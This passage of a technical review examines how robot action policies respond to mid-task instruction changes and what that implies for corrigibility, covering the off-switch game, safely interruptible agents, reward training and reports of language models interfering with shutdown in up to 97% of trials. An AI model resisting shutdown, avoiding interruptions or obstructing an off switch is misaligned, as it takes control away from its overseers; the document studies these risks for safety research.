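A second round of collection and training, with switches at step 40, raised success from the original 28.9% to 46.7% at step 40 and from 17.8% to 37.8% at step 60. *DeRail* also adapted ReSteer's public code to the same test and gave it the same number of additional recordings. After both of its stages, ReSteer reached 31.1% at step 40 and 30.0% at step 60. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison, and it used only 148 joined examples for 90 possible switches, so it may understate what ReSteer can do with more data.

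### Preserving the pretrained model

ReSteer and CAS deal with tasks the policy has already learned. DeLock, from Huang and colleagues' work on lock-in, deals with instructions missing from the fine-tuning data and is applied during both fine-tuning and inference.

During fine-tuning, it discourages changes to the visual encoder. A penalty of this kind typically takes the form

L = L_imitation + μ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

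where θ is the encoder's current weights, θ₀ is its weights before fine-tuning, and μ sets how much a change costs. The policy can still learn the new movement, but it has a reason to keep its existing ability to recognise objects that the new recordings don't include. A μ that is too large would make it hard to adapt to an unfamiliar camera or kitchen.

This penalty was enough for most new objects and colours but for none of the new locations. DeLock therefore adds a second part, contrastive prompting, which acts while the robot runs. It queries the policy with both the new instruction and the old one from fine-tuning, and uses the difference to guide the policy as it refines noise into a movement. This is similar to CAS, but DeLock takes the comparison instruction from the fine-tuning data instead of searching for nearby tasks. Choosing that instruction is straightforward after fine-tuning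 on a single task, but less so after fine-tuning on 50.

DeLock might also help with mid-task switches, since the subtraction is so similar, but Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether it does.

### Better wording and input without words

Sometimes the policy has the necessary skill but uses it only when the instruction is worded differently. Jeong and colleagues' language model, described in the section on Gemini Robotics, learns from trial runs which wordings work, but their experiments didn't include a change of task.

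Some corrections are hard to put into words. "A bit to the left" doesn't specify a distance, and a user may not know the name of an object. In the trials by Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, the user could click on the camera image, and the software inserted the position into the text command. The click identifies which of two bananas the user means without a description.

Flow Control and Token Steering, from June 2026, let a user adjust the robot's motion directly when words are too imprecise. ITPS, an earlier method, lets a person use physical or on-screen input to select among movements the policy already considers likely. Chen and colleagues point out that ITPS can choose only from behaviours the policy has learned. If nearly all the policy's likely movements lead to the bottle, the person may have no suitable one to select. A person who nudges the arm also has to keep paying attention, whereas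 they would ideally need to give a changed instruction only once.

### What the gains imply about the cause

CAS helps to show whether switches fail because the instruction has too little effect or because the policy lacks the skill. It changes no weights and teaches no new skills, but with CAS, π0.5 went from completing about one in 17 switches in the middle CALVIN range to more than half. For those switches, the policy must already have had the skill, and the new instruction must have had at least a small effect on its predictions. This fits *DeRail*'s finding that the differences between instructions become much smaller in the action expert but don't vanish.

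The LIBERO results are less clear. With CAS, more than half of π0.5's switches at step 25 still failed. The policy may lack the skill to recover from some of those positions, or the subtraction may give the wrong direction. Training on successful switches then improved the results further, as would be expected under either explanation.

CAS also improved performance when the instruction did not change. *DeRail* started the arm in 42 positions that were much closer to the usual paths for some tasks than for others, and gave it a single instruction at the start. With CAS, success rose from 25.5% to 39.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 30.2% to 40.5% for π0. This agrees with the earlier CALVIN comparison, in which the arm's position seemed to cause most of the failures.

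ReSteer's gains fit the explanation that the training data lacks contrasting examples, but they don't prove it. Extra recordings from unusual positions might help even without a contrast between instructions. A stricter test would add the same number of recordings from the same positions, but with the old instruction and task, and check whether switching improved as much.

### Late switches, unfamiliar tasks and held objects

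Late switches remain unreliable even with the best of these methods. In the last CALVIN range, CAS brought no policy above 20.4%. In LIBERO, π0.5 still failed more than 60% of switches at step 60 after two rounds of training. Step 60 is three seconds into the movement at the simulator's speed.

In every switching test, the new task is one the robot has already learned. ReSteer improves performance on "unseen" switches, but these are new pairings of familiar tasks. Steerable Policies and DeLock come closer to testing unlearned tasks, since both handle objects or instructions missing from the fine-tuning labels, but in their experiments the robot isn't pursuing a different goal when the instruction arrives.

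Instruction changes while the robot is holding an object are the least tested case. In the only kitchen switch that began with something in the gripper, both tasks used the same bowl and only the destination changed. ReSteer matches transport states, in which the robot is carrying an object, with other transport states. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method therefore has no obvious way to generate a recording in which the robot puts down a bowl to fetch a tea bag. CAS does not correct the gripper action and uses the policy's prediction for the new instruction. If the policy predicts a closed gripper, CAS may carry the old object to the new target, and if it predicts an open one, the robot drops the object wherever the arm is.

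## What responsiveness shows about corrigibility in imitation-trained policies

If these repairs worked perfectly, a robot would change its task or hold still whenever anyone asked. It would be steerable from every state but might still not be corrigible, because corrigibility also covers corrections that aren't given as instructions, such as retraining the robot or cutting its power.

### What corrigibility requires

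Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have incentives to resist. They set out four minimum requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
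- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems. Any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

The switching tests come close to only the first requirement, and they don't fully test it, because asking a robot to lift a different block doesn't change its weights or cut its power. A spoken "stop" is closer to a shutdown. No switching or stopping test so far has checked whether a robot would alert anyone to a broken microphone.

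### Why a goal-maximising agent would resist

The argument that agents will resist correction applies to those that choose actions by their expected outcomes. Such an agent scores every possible outcome with a utility function U. Once it is shut down, it can do nothing more to raise the score. If the programmers replace U, the agent's later actions will serve the new function, which usually means a lower score on U. So for almost any U, the agent has a reason to prevent both shutdown and the replacement of U, even without a built-in instinct for survival.

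An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show why it is hard to set the right reward. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent shuts down and collects a reward c.

For example, suppose that the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the chance of a press is normally 50%. The agent can also block the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Either kind of interference reduces the value of the work to 9. The expected scores are

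- no interference: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- blocking: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoking: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent does better by blocking the button than by leaving it alone if c is below 7.75, and better by provoking a press if c is above 10.25. The safe range between these values shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses nothing, only c = 10 removes both incentives, by making the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button.

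Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down on request, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the request, ensures that any agents it builds behave the same way, and otherwise lets it do its normal work. In 2015 they knew of none that met all these conditions. They doubted that penalties for interference would help, because the agent would have a reason to look for kinds of interference the penalties didn't cover. They thought it would be better to design a system that never has an incentive to resist.

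### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for conditions under which a robot has a positive reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure how valuable a proposed action would be. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

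Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's expected values are

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better than the next best option by 4. For a human who always chooses correctly, the general formula for this advantage is

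Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

where U is now the value of the action to the human. Here the two terms are 6 and 4. The 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents by using the switch.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10, so the advantage vanishes. Any chance of human error then makes deferring worse. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, with p at least one half, and let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better only if

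e < 1 − p

In other words, the human's error rate must be lower than the robot's estimate of its own. The table shows this for several values of p.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is never wrong | Defer to a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too sure what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with a human of limited rationality,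 the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

However, uncertainty isn't always enough to make an agent accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide whether to act. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

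The game doesn't describe a policy like π0 very well. Imitation learning trains π0 to output movements, not to estimate their value to anyone or to compare acting with deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* warns against machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty, because they might disable their own off switches. That warning applies to a robot that chooses between options by their estimated value. If π0 doesn't choose that way, it lacks both this reason to disable a switch and the reason to keep one working.

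### The argument from the imitation loss

The optimistic argument is that imitation learning can produce a skilled robot without giving it a reason to resist correction. The imitation loss depends only on how closely the network's outputs match what the human did at each recorded moment. Because the recordings are made before training begins, the network's output at one moment doesn't affect what it observes next or how training scores its later outputs. A network that would push a person's hand away from the off switch gets no better score than one that wouldn't, as long as both reproduce the recorded movements equally well.

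Reward training differs from imitation training because later rewards depend on earlier actions. If a robot gets a reward for each item it clears, keeping a person away from the off switch could let it clear more items, and training could reinforce that action. The imitation loss gives no credit for keeping the person away, and the action raises the loss if the human did something else at that moment in the recording.

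The argument applies to both policies in Hi Robot, since Shi and colleagues trained both to reproduce examples. World-action models also learn to predict future images or states, but a model can learn to do this without preferring one future over another.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a broader claim from 2015 that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. They answer with Stephen Omohundro's 2008 point that staying on is useful for achieving almost any objective. The argument from the imitation loss is harder to answer this way because its premise is that training doesn't give the network an objective about outcomes.

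The argument matters more because imitation can produce capable robots. Several of these policies complete more than 90% of ordinary LIBERO tasks, and Hi Robot can make a sandwich to order. In the model used by Soares and colleagues, resistance comes from choosing actions by their expected outcomes, not from skill. If imitation supplies the skill without that way of choosing, robots could become much more capable without acquiring a reason to resist. This is close to what Soares and colleagues hoped for, a system that never has an incentive to resist.

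One weakness of this argument is that the loss doesn't penalise resistance in situations that the recordings leave out. As with the red and blue blocks, many networks can fit the same recordings but behave differently in those situations. The argument rules out one pressure towards resistance, but a network could still become resistant in some other way.

Outcomes can also influence training through the choice of recordings. For its CALVIN experiments, *DeRail* kept only scripted demonstrations that the simulator confirmed as successful, and ReSteer adds the policy's own successful runs to its training data. Selecting for success could favour resistance if some runs succeeded because the robot had prevented an interruption. In ReSteer, it instead favours switching tasks, because a run counts as successful only if the robot completes the new task.

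### A pull towards a task that nobody requested

CALVIN-Custom-Switch gives a strong reason to doubt that a robot is defending its original goal when it continues towards the red block after a user has asked for the blue one. In that protocol, a script moves the arm partway towards the object for one task, and the policy receives only the instruction for another. The policies still failed nearly every time from the latest positions. They had never received the first task, so they can't have been defending it as an earlier assignment.

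The evidence that the arm is drawn towards the source task in particular is less direct. The counts of wrongly completed tasks come from separate runs, in which the policies did receive the source instruction. For CALVIN-Custom-Switch, the best evidence comes from the simpler version of CAS, which subtracts only the movement that π0 predicts for the source task. This version succeeded in 35.4% of switches in the middle range. Subtracting the movement for a random task other than the target, with the same weight, succeeded in 22.1%, even though the random task would be the source task about a third of the time. The arm therefore seems to be drawn towards the source task, although only its position connects it with that task.

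Starting positions have a similar effect even without a source task. *DeRail* ran trials from 42 positions close to some tasks' usual paths, and all three policies tested did worse than on ordinary LIBERO-Goal, although π0.5 still succeeded 74.0% of the time. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar positions, but none of it can come from continuing to follow an earlier instruction.

In another *DeRail* experiment, the robot's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal. The researchers repeated the test that changed OpenVLA-OFT's instruction to "remain still" after 25 steps, but also moved the gripper 1 to 3 centimetres in a random direction. The robot still completed the original task in 88% to 100% of trials. Returning to a task after a disturbance is often a sign of a goal, but a policy that aims afresh from each new camera image would do the same. The researchers also used only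 displacements that left the gripper closer to the original task's recorded path than to the other two.

The weights could also encode a goal that doesn't depend on any instruction, such as finishing whichever task the arm is closest to. The CALVIN test can't rule this out, but it would be a strange goal for a policy to defend, since anyone could change it by moving the arm, and the trajectory prior is a simpler explanation.

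### Systems that remember the task

This inference is strongest for policies whose inputs contain no record of earlier instructions. LingBot-VA normally keeps some of its past images and actions between predictions, and *DeRail* cleared them when the instruction changed. Without that step, traces of the old task could have remained in the model's inputs.

Hi Robot goes further by keeping the user's earlier request as text, though the user can replace it at any time. The stored request can stay the same while the arm and the scene change, so a system could in principle act to protect it, but storing a request doesn't mean the system will do so. The CALVIN result doesn't show how such a system would behave.

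### Conditioning and deference

Even perfect responsiveness might only show that the text input works. A policy that followed every sentence would obey "keep your arm over the off switch" as readily as "put the cup down". The policy's formula has a single text input, which doesn't distinguish a correction from an ordinary request.

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is evidence about the robot's action. If the human switches the robot off, the action was probably bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a switch that lightning might trip at random. A random shutdown gives the robot no information about the value of its action, so the robot never gains by waiting for one. When a user corrects π0, the new instruction may change its movement, but π0 doesn't learn that the old movement was a mistake.

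A robot without motives of its own may not need to defer, so long as people can change what it does. A table-clearing robot, for example, doesn't have to understand why someone wants the bowl back. But corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, has four requirements that go beyond this. A policy like π0 tolerates retraining and power cuts in the sense that nothing in its training gives it a reason to oppose them. It has few ways to deceive anyone, since it outputs only movements, and it builds no other agents. But it fails the third requirement because it has no learned response to a broken safety measure. I would therefore call it tolerant of correction at best, not corrigible.

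### Whose instruction counts

Corrigibility also depends on whose corrections a system accepts. Soares and colleagues define it in terms of the system's programmers, but a household robot gets most of its instructions from users. Hi Robot's policies receive no input that identifies the speaker.

Greater steerability can make a robot easier to misuse. A robot that responds to every request, whatever position it is in, will also carry a laptop to a thief who asks for it. If a designer made the robot refuse requests from strangers, it would score lower on a switching test that didn't record who was speaking.

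Who should be allowed to correct a robot probably depends on the correction. Almost anyone should be able to stop it, since the person whose sleeve is caught may be a visitor. An unnecessary stop usually does little harm, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car shouldn't have an off switch that a toddler can use. Changing the task should require more authority than stopping the robot, and changing the weights should require even more.

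A developer could check the speaker's identity before passing a request to the policy, or include the identity in the policy's text input. The second approach would need training examples in which the same words from different people lead to different movements. Checking identity outside the policy is simpler and can still let anyone use the stop command.

### Robots that had no chance to resist

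The lack of resistance in these experiments isn't evidence that the policies wouldn't resist. In the simulations, the tasks involve blocks, bowls and drawers, and software changes the instruction from outside, so no movement of the arm could prevent the change.

If R is the hypothesis that a policy would resist when it could, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(no resistance observed | R) / P(no resistance observed | not R)

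When resistance is impossible, the probability of seeing none is 1 under both hypotheses, so the observation favours neither. Physical robots have slightly more opportunity to resist. A user of Hi Robot wears a microphone that the robot's arm might be able to knock away, but nothing in the demonstrations would teach the robot to associate the microphone with a change of task.

Soares and colleagues write that it is straightforward to make a less powerful agent shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty appears only when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who might press it. Current motion policies probably fall below that level, so the case for optimism rests mainly on how training works, and much less on the robots' behaviour so far.

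### Imitating people who have goals

The people in the recordings have goals. An operator who drops a slice of tomato picks it up again because they are making a sandwich. A network that could infer the operator's goal might predict such recoveries better than one that had memorised typical paths. With enough varied recordings, imitation could therefore produce a policy that works towards an outcome, even though the loss doesn't measure outcomes. Developers would welcome this because it would make the robot more reliable.

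VLAs also start from models trained on web text and images, which presumably include many stories about people and machines that resist being stopped. Some of what the models learned from those stories may remain after fine-tuning on robot data.

On the other hand, a policy that copies an operator's goal should also copy how the operator handles an interruption. An operator who hears "stop" normally stops, so if the recordings included such moments, the imitation loss would favour compliance. Robix and VITA-E already add interruptions to their training data. Most other recordings contain none, so they don't show whether the robot should comply or keep going.

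*DeRail* suggests that the policies it tested copied movements more than goals. A view of only the gripper and the bowl was usually enough to trigger a grasp, and starting the arm a few centimetres higher sent it towards the stove instead. But these policies had learned a handful of tasks from narrow sets of recordings. A policy trained on thousands of hours of people recovering from mistakes is more likely to represent what those people were trying to do, so results from small simulations may not apply to it.

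### Failing to stop without a motive

If a person's sleeve is caught, an arm that keeps moving is just as dangerous whether the cause is a trajectory prior or a plan. In the 100 steps after the instruction changed to "remain still", OpenVLA-OFT ended up an average of 23 centimetres from where it had been, which would be dangerous near a person. A developer can't excuse that result by saying the policy had no harmful intent.

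The reason a policy fails to respond affects which remedies will work. For an imitation-trained policy, more recordings of switches and stops should reduce inertia, and a halt that bypasses the policy should work every time, because the policy does nothing to anticipate it. Both remedies are less dependable with an agent that has a reason to resist, because it might comply during training and look for a way around the halt later. Greater skill would also make such an agent harder to stop, whereas a more skilled imitator might just be better at following instructions.

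### Telling inertia from resistance

The two explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of the situation and keep the rest the same.

| Change | Inertia predicts | Resistance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the same position with or without an earlier instruction | The same movement | More persistence after an earlier instruction |
| The old task becomes more important, but the scene looks the same | No consistent change | More persistence |
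| The robot receives a warning that someone will soon stop it | No consistent change | Hurrying, or an attempt to prevent the stop |
| The off switch moves to another part of the table | Movement still follows the old object | Some movement follows the switch |
| A working switch replaces an identical dummy | No change | Guarding or avoiding the working switch |

The first comparison requires a system with some memory, since a policy without memory can't distinguish the two situations. The second and third usually require extra text, and unfamiliar text can change a policy's movements for reasons unrelated to what the text means. Researchers would therefore need control sentences of similar length that mention neither the stakes nor a stop.

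Actions aimed at the person, the microphone or the switch would be the clearest sign of resistance, especially if they slowed down the task. Soares and colleagues describe this pattern formally. An agent chooses action a⁻ over a default action a* although

v(a*) > v(a⁻) and P(press | a*) > P(press | a⁻)

where v is the value of the action for the agent's ordinary work if nobody presses the button. The agent gives up some of that value to make a press less likely. They caution that an innocent action can fit the same description. An agent might, for example, put extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, which would also reassure its programmers. An arm can also hit a microphone by accident. The comparison with a dummy switch helps here, because accidents should be about equally common with both.

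A version of this test would be easy to run in the CALVIN scene, which already contains a button that the policies have learned to press. Researchers could make the button end the episode, mention this in the instruction, and check whether the arm avoids the button more than it does when the button has no effect. A policy like π0.5 would probably behave the same in both cases. But that would be weak evidence unless the policy could also use the information, for instance by pressing the button when told only to end the episode. A high-level policy that reasons in words is much more likely to be able to do this, so its behaviour around the button would be more informative.

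## How reward training and language-model planners change the picture

The reason to expect little resistance to interruption from imitation-trained policies is that their training loss ignores outcomes. Some newer policies also learn from whether the robot finished its task and how quickly. An interruption usually makes that outcome worse, so training can reinforce any behavior that happens to prevent interruptions.

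### How a robot learns to avoid interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Counting one reward per job, the average reward for a trip outside is then 0.5, less than for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the reward function was correct and the robot's owner wanted the boxes brought in.

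This robot never touches its off switch, but it avoids the place where people use the switch. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data isn't a safe fix, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias.

They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in the world. In state s, the robot takes action a with probability

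θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the robot's ordinary policy, π_INT is what it does when interrupted (such as standing still), I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

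### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways of learning from reward. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the best action in the next state s′.
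- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action the robot actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a robot can choose between two routes. The slow route earns 0.9 per step. The fast route earns 1 per step, but its second step passes an operator who stops the robot half the time, and when stopped, the robot earns nothing for that step. This example takes its numbers, but not its routes, from Orseau and Armstrong.

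| Route | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 | at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75 |
| Slow | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 | 1.8 |

The last 0.5 in the fast route's value assumes that nobody stops the robot again. Sarsa learns the values in the right-hand column, so a robot trained with it takes the slow route and avoids the operator. Q-learning assumes that the robot will carry on past the operator, which is still worth 2. The forced stop therefore lowers its estimate for stopping there but leaves its estimate for the fast route at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

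Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When the operator forces an action, the modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes its target using an action drawn from the robot's ordinary policy rather than the forced one.

Both proofs concern behavior in the limit and assume a finite number of states and a robot that keeps trying every action. An operator who always stopped the robot in the same place would prevent that exploration, so θ has to start below 1 and rise gradually. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ = 1 − 1/ln t, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller numerator would reduce that share, but few people would want an emergency stop that the robot sometimes ignores.

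The guarantee also depends on how the developer records the interruption. If someone cuts the power and the developer labels the run a failure in the training data, even Q-learning will attribute the failure to where the robot went.

MIRI's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new angle on corrigibility, a problem the AI safety institute has also published on. The work covers only part of that problem. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to block the off switch, but it also has no reason to put down a hot pan before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem.

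### Reward training in π∗0.6

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a successor to π0.5 with reward. The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned copies for single tasks such as making espresso. Each copy practised its task on real robots while people labelled each run a success or failure and sometimes took over by remote control.

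The reward is 0 for the last step of a successful run, a large penalty for the last step of a failed one, and −1 for every other step. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward still to come. The advantage of an action is then

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

where o_t is what the robot senses at time t. A is positive if the run went better over those N steps than the value function predicted. Training adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The policy learns to reproduce both kinds, and at run time the robot always gets the positive label.

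Practice more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so under the same reward, a ten-second pause subtracts 500 points if the clock keeps running. A movement that prevented the pause would probably get the positive label.

The robot would first have to make that movement by chance. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy, relying on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions. A laundry-folding arm that explores this way is unlikely to discover how to keep people from stopping it, and they report no such case.

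### What human takeovers teach

When a person takes over, the training data labels that person's actions as positive regardless of their estimated advantage, on the assumption that experts correct the robot well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to GR00T on humanoid robots in shops. The policy therefore learns to recover from a mistake as the person did, but not to let the person take over, because the recorded actions begin after the person has control.

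Like Sarsa, the value function learns from what happened in the recorded runs, which can include the parts that a person steered. If takeovers usually rescue a run, situations that lead to one will look valuable and the policy could learn to seek them, while if takeovers usually waste time, it could learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to rule out both. Amin and colleagues say they could extend their method to use an off-policy estimator, the family that includes Q-learning, but chose the simpler on-policy kind because it was reliable.

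### Other ways to train on outcomes

A common alternative is PPO, which directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train OpenVLA to pick up objects in simulation. PPO worked better than two methods borrowed from language-model training, and the training took about 42 hours on one graphics processor. *VLA-RFT* (2025) replaces the ordinary simulator with a learned world model. Other systems leave the VLA mostly unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements or choose among them.

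PPO is a policy-search method, and Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether all such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Their proofs therefore don't cover PPO or the method behind π∗0.6.

### No test before and after reward training

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a VLA's steerability before and after reward training on a fixed task. The closest experiments test responses to other changes. Liu, Gao and colleagues moved the object during an episode and, in separate tests, reworded the instruction. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reward training helped substantially with changes in positions and movement, and moderately with unfamiliar objects and wording. The *VLA-RFT* experiments displaced objects and the arm.

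*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that reward training raised the success rate from 70.8% to 73.7% in the simulator used for that training, without causing the model to forget other tasks. It attributes the gains partly to more decisive movement. Moving more decisively helps a robot finish a task, but could make it harder to redirect.

Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) formally prove the earlier point that a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its imitation loss once the robot's state reveals its task.

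Reward training can change this, because a robot makes mistakes when it practises. Suppose the instruction is "red" and the arm drifts towards the blue block. A policy that ignores the instruction will lift the blue block and lose the reward, so training now favours using the instruction. However, the robot must practise several tasks in the same scene for this to happen. A copy of π∗0.6 that practises only making espresso would not learn to use the instruction this way. It also starts with fine-tuning on a single task, and *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) found that fine-tuning on limited data often makes VLAs ignore language in favour of visual shortcuts.

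### What ReSteer's practice stage shows

The closest thing to evidence on reward training is ReSteer's self-refinement, in which a policy trains on its own successful switches. Chen and colleagues found that self-refinement improved switching both with and without their artificially joined examples, so it helped on its own.

Keeping only successes is a simple form of reward training. If R is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the basic policy-gradient update follows

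E[R · ∇ log π(run)]

Failed runs add nothing to the gradient, and successful runs add the same gradient as imitating them would. Training on outcomes can therefore make a policy more responsive, provided that success is defined as following the new instruction.

The same procedure could have the opposite effect if the reward is for a fixed task. If a user asks for a different task halfway through each of 100 practice runs, the robot might switch in 40, finish the old task in 45, and do neither in 15. ReSteer would train on the 40, but a developer who rewarded only the old task would train on the 45 and so teach the robot to ignore the user. If nobody interrupts during practice, which is probably more common, the reward doesn't measure whether the robot switches.

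Li and colleagues provide some further evidence that the content of the training runs matters most. The released π0.5 followed 1.2% of late switches between two identical bowls. A version of π0.5 followed 85.2% after imitation training, without any reward, on 589 runs in which a scripted teacher moved the arm towards the new bowl.

### The task as text in the planner

In a two-level robot such as Hi Robot, the task also exists as text in the high-level model. After the arm stops, "clear the table" may still be in that model's context, and its next command may be "pick up the plate". This could be mere persistence, like the motion policy's tendency to move towards the old object. But a language model can also reason about what is preventing the table from being cleared, including the person who keeps stopping the arm. The software that handles a stop should therefore block new commands until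 someone releases the stop.

Developers have begun to train the planner on outcomes too. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner acts by sending sentences to a VLA, and it learns from reward which ones get the task done. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains a language-model planner above a VLA whose weights stay fixed. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 19.2% to 66.7% with supervised fine-tuning and to 72.2% with reward training.

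Choosing among sentences makes exploration more efficient, because each sentence produces a complete, meaningful movement. It could also make obstructive actions easier to find. An arm moving at random would rarely put a box in front of its off switch, but a planner could do it with one command if the VLA knew how to move boxes. None of these experiments tested whether planners find such actions.

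### Language models and shutdown

Some language models, including one controlling a robot, have interfered with shutdown in tests. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown must work out which instruction takes priority, and it could mistakenly put the task first without having any goal of staying on.

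*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some of the evidence supports this explanation, since the models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. But some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which usually holds the developer's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. A model that was only trying to rank conflicting instructions should have been more likely to obey it in the system prompt.

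The 97% is the highest figure, and the models varied widely. Even an explicit instruction can leave the priority unclear if the instruction to finish the task is equally firm. Ambiguity probably explains some of the interference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. A strong learned tendency to finish tasks would be enough to explain the rest, without a drive to survive. A household robot should stop even when the instruction is ambiguous, because people who want a robot to stop rarely word the request carefully.

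### Which layer each result concerns

The switching tests and ReSteer's practice stage concern the motion policy. Because the shutdown tests involve language models, they are relevant to the planner but provide little evidence about a network like π0, which outputs only movements.

π∗0.6 combines both functions in one network, which writes a short subtask before it moves. The advantage label comes after the subtask text and directly affects only the actions, so the reward mainly shapes how the robot moves, not what it decides to do next. In *AgenticRoboRL* the reward shapes the commands and leaves the motion policy unchanged. The argument from the imitation loss can therefore still hold for the arm in such a robot while failing for its planner.

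A planner that resisted correction would have to act through the motion policy. At present, an arm that fails to follow many mid-task commands would also fail to follow some of the planner's obstructive ones. Making the policy easier to steer would remove this accidental protection.
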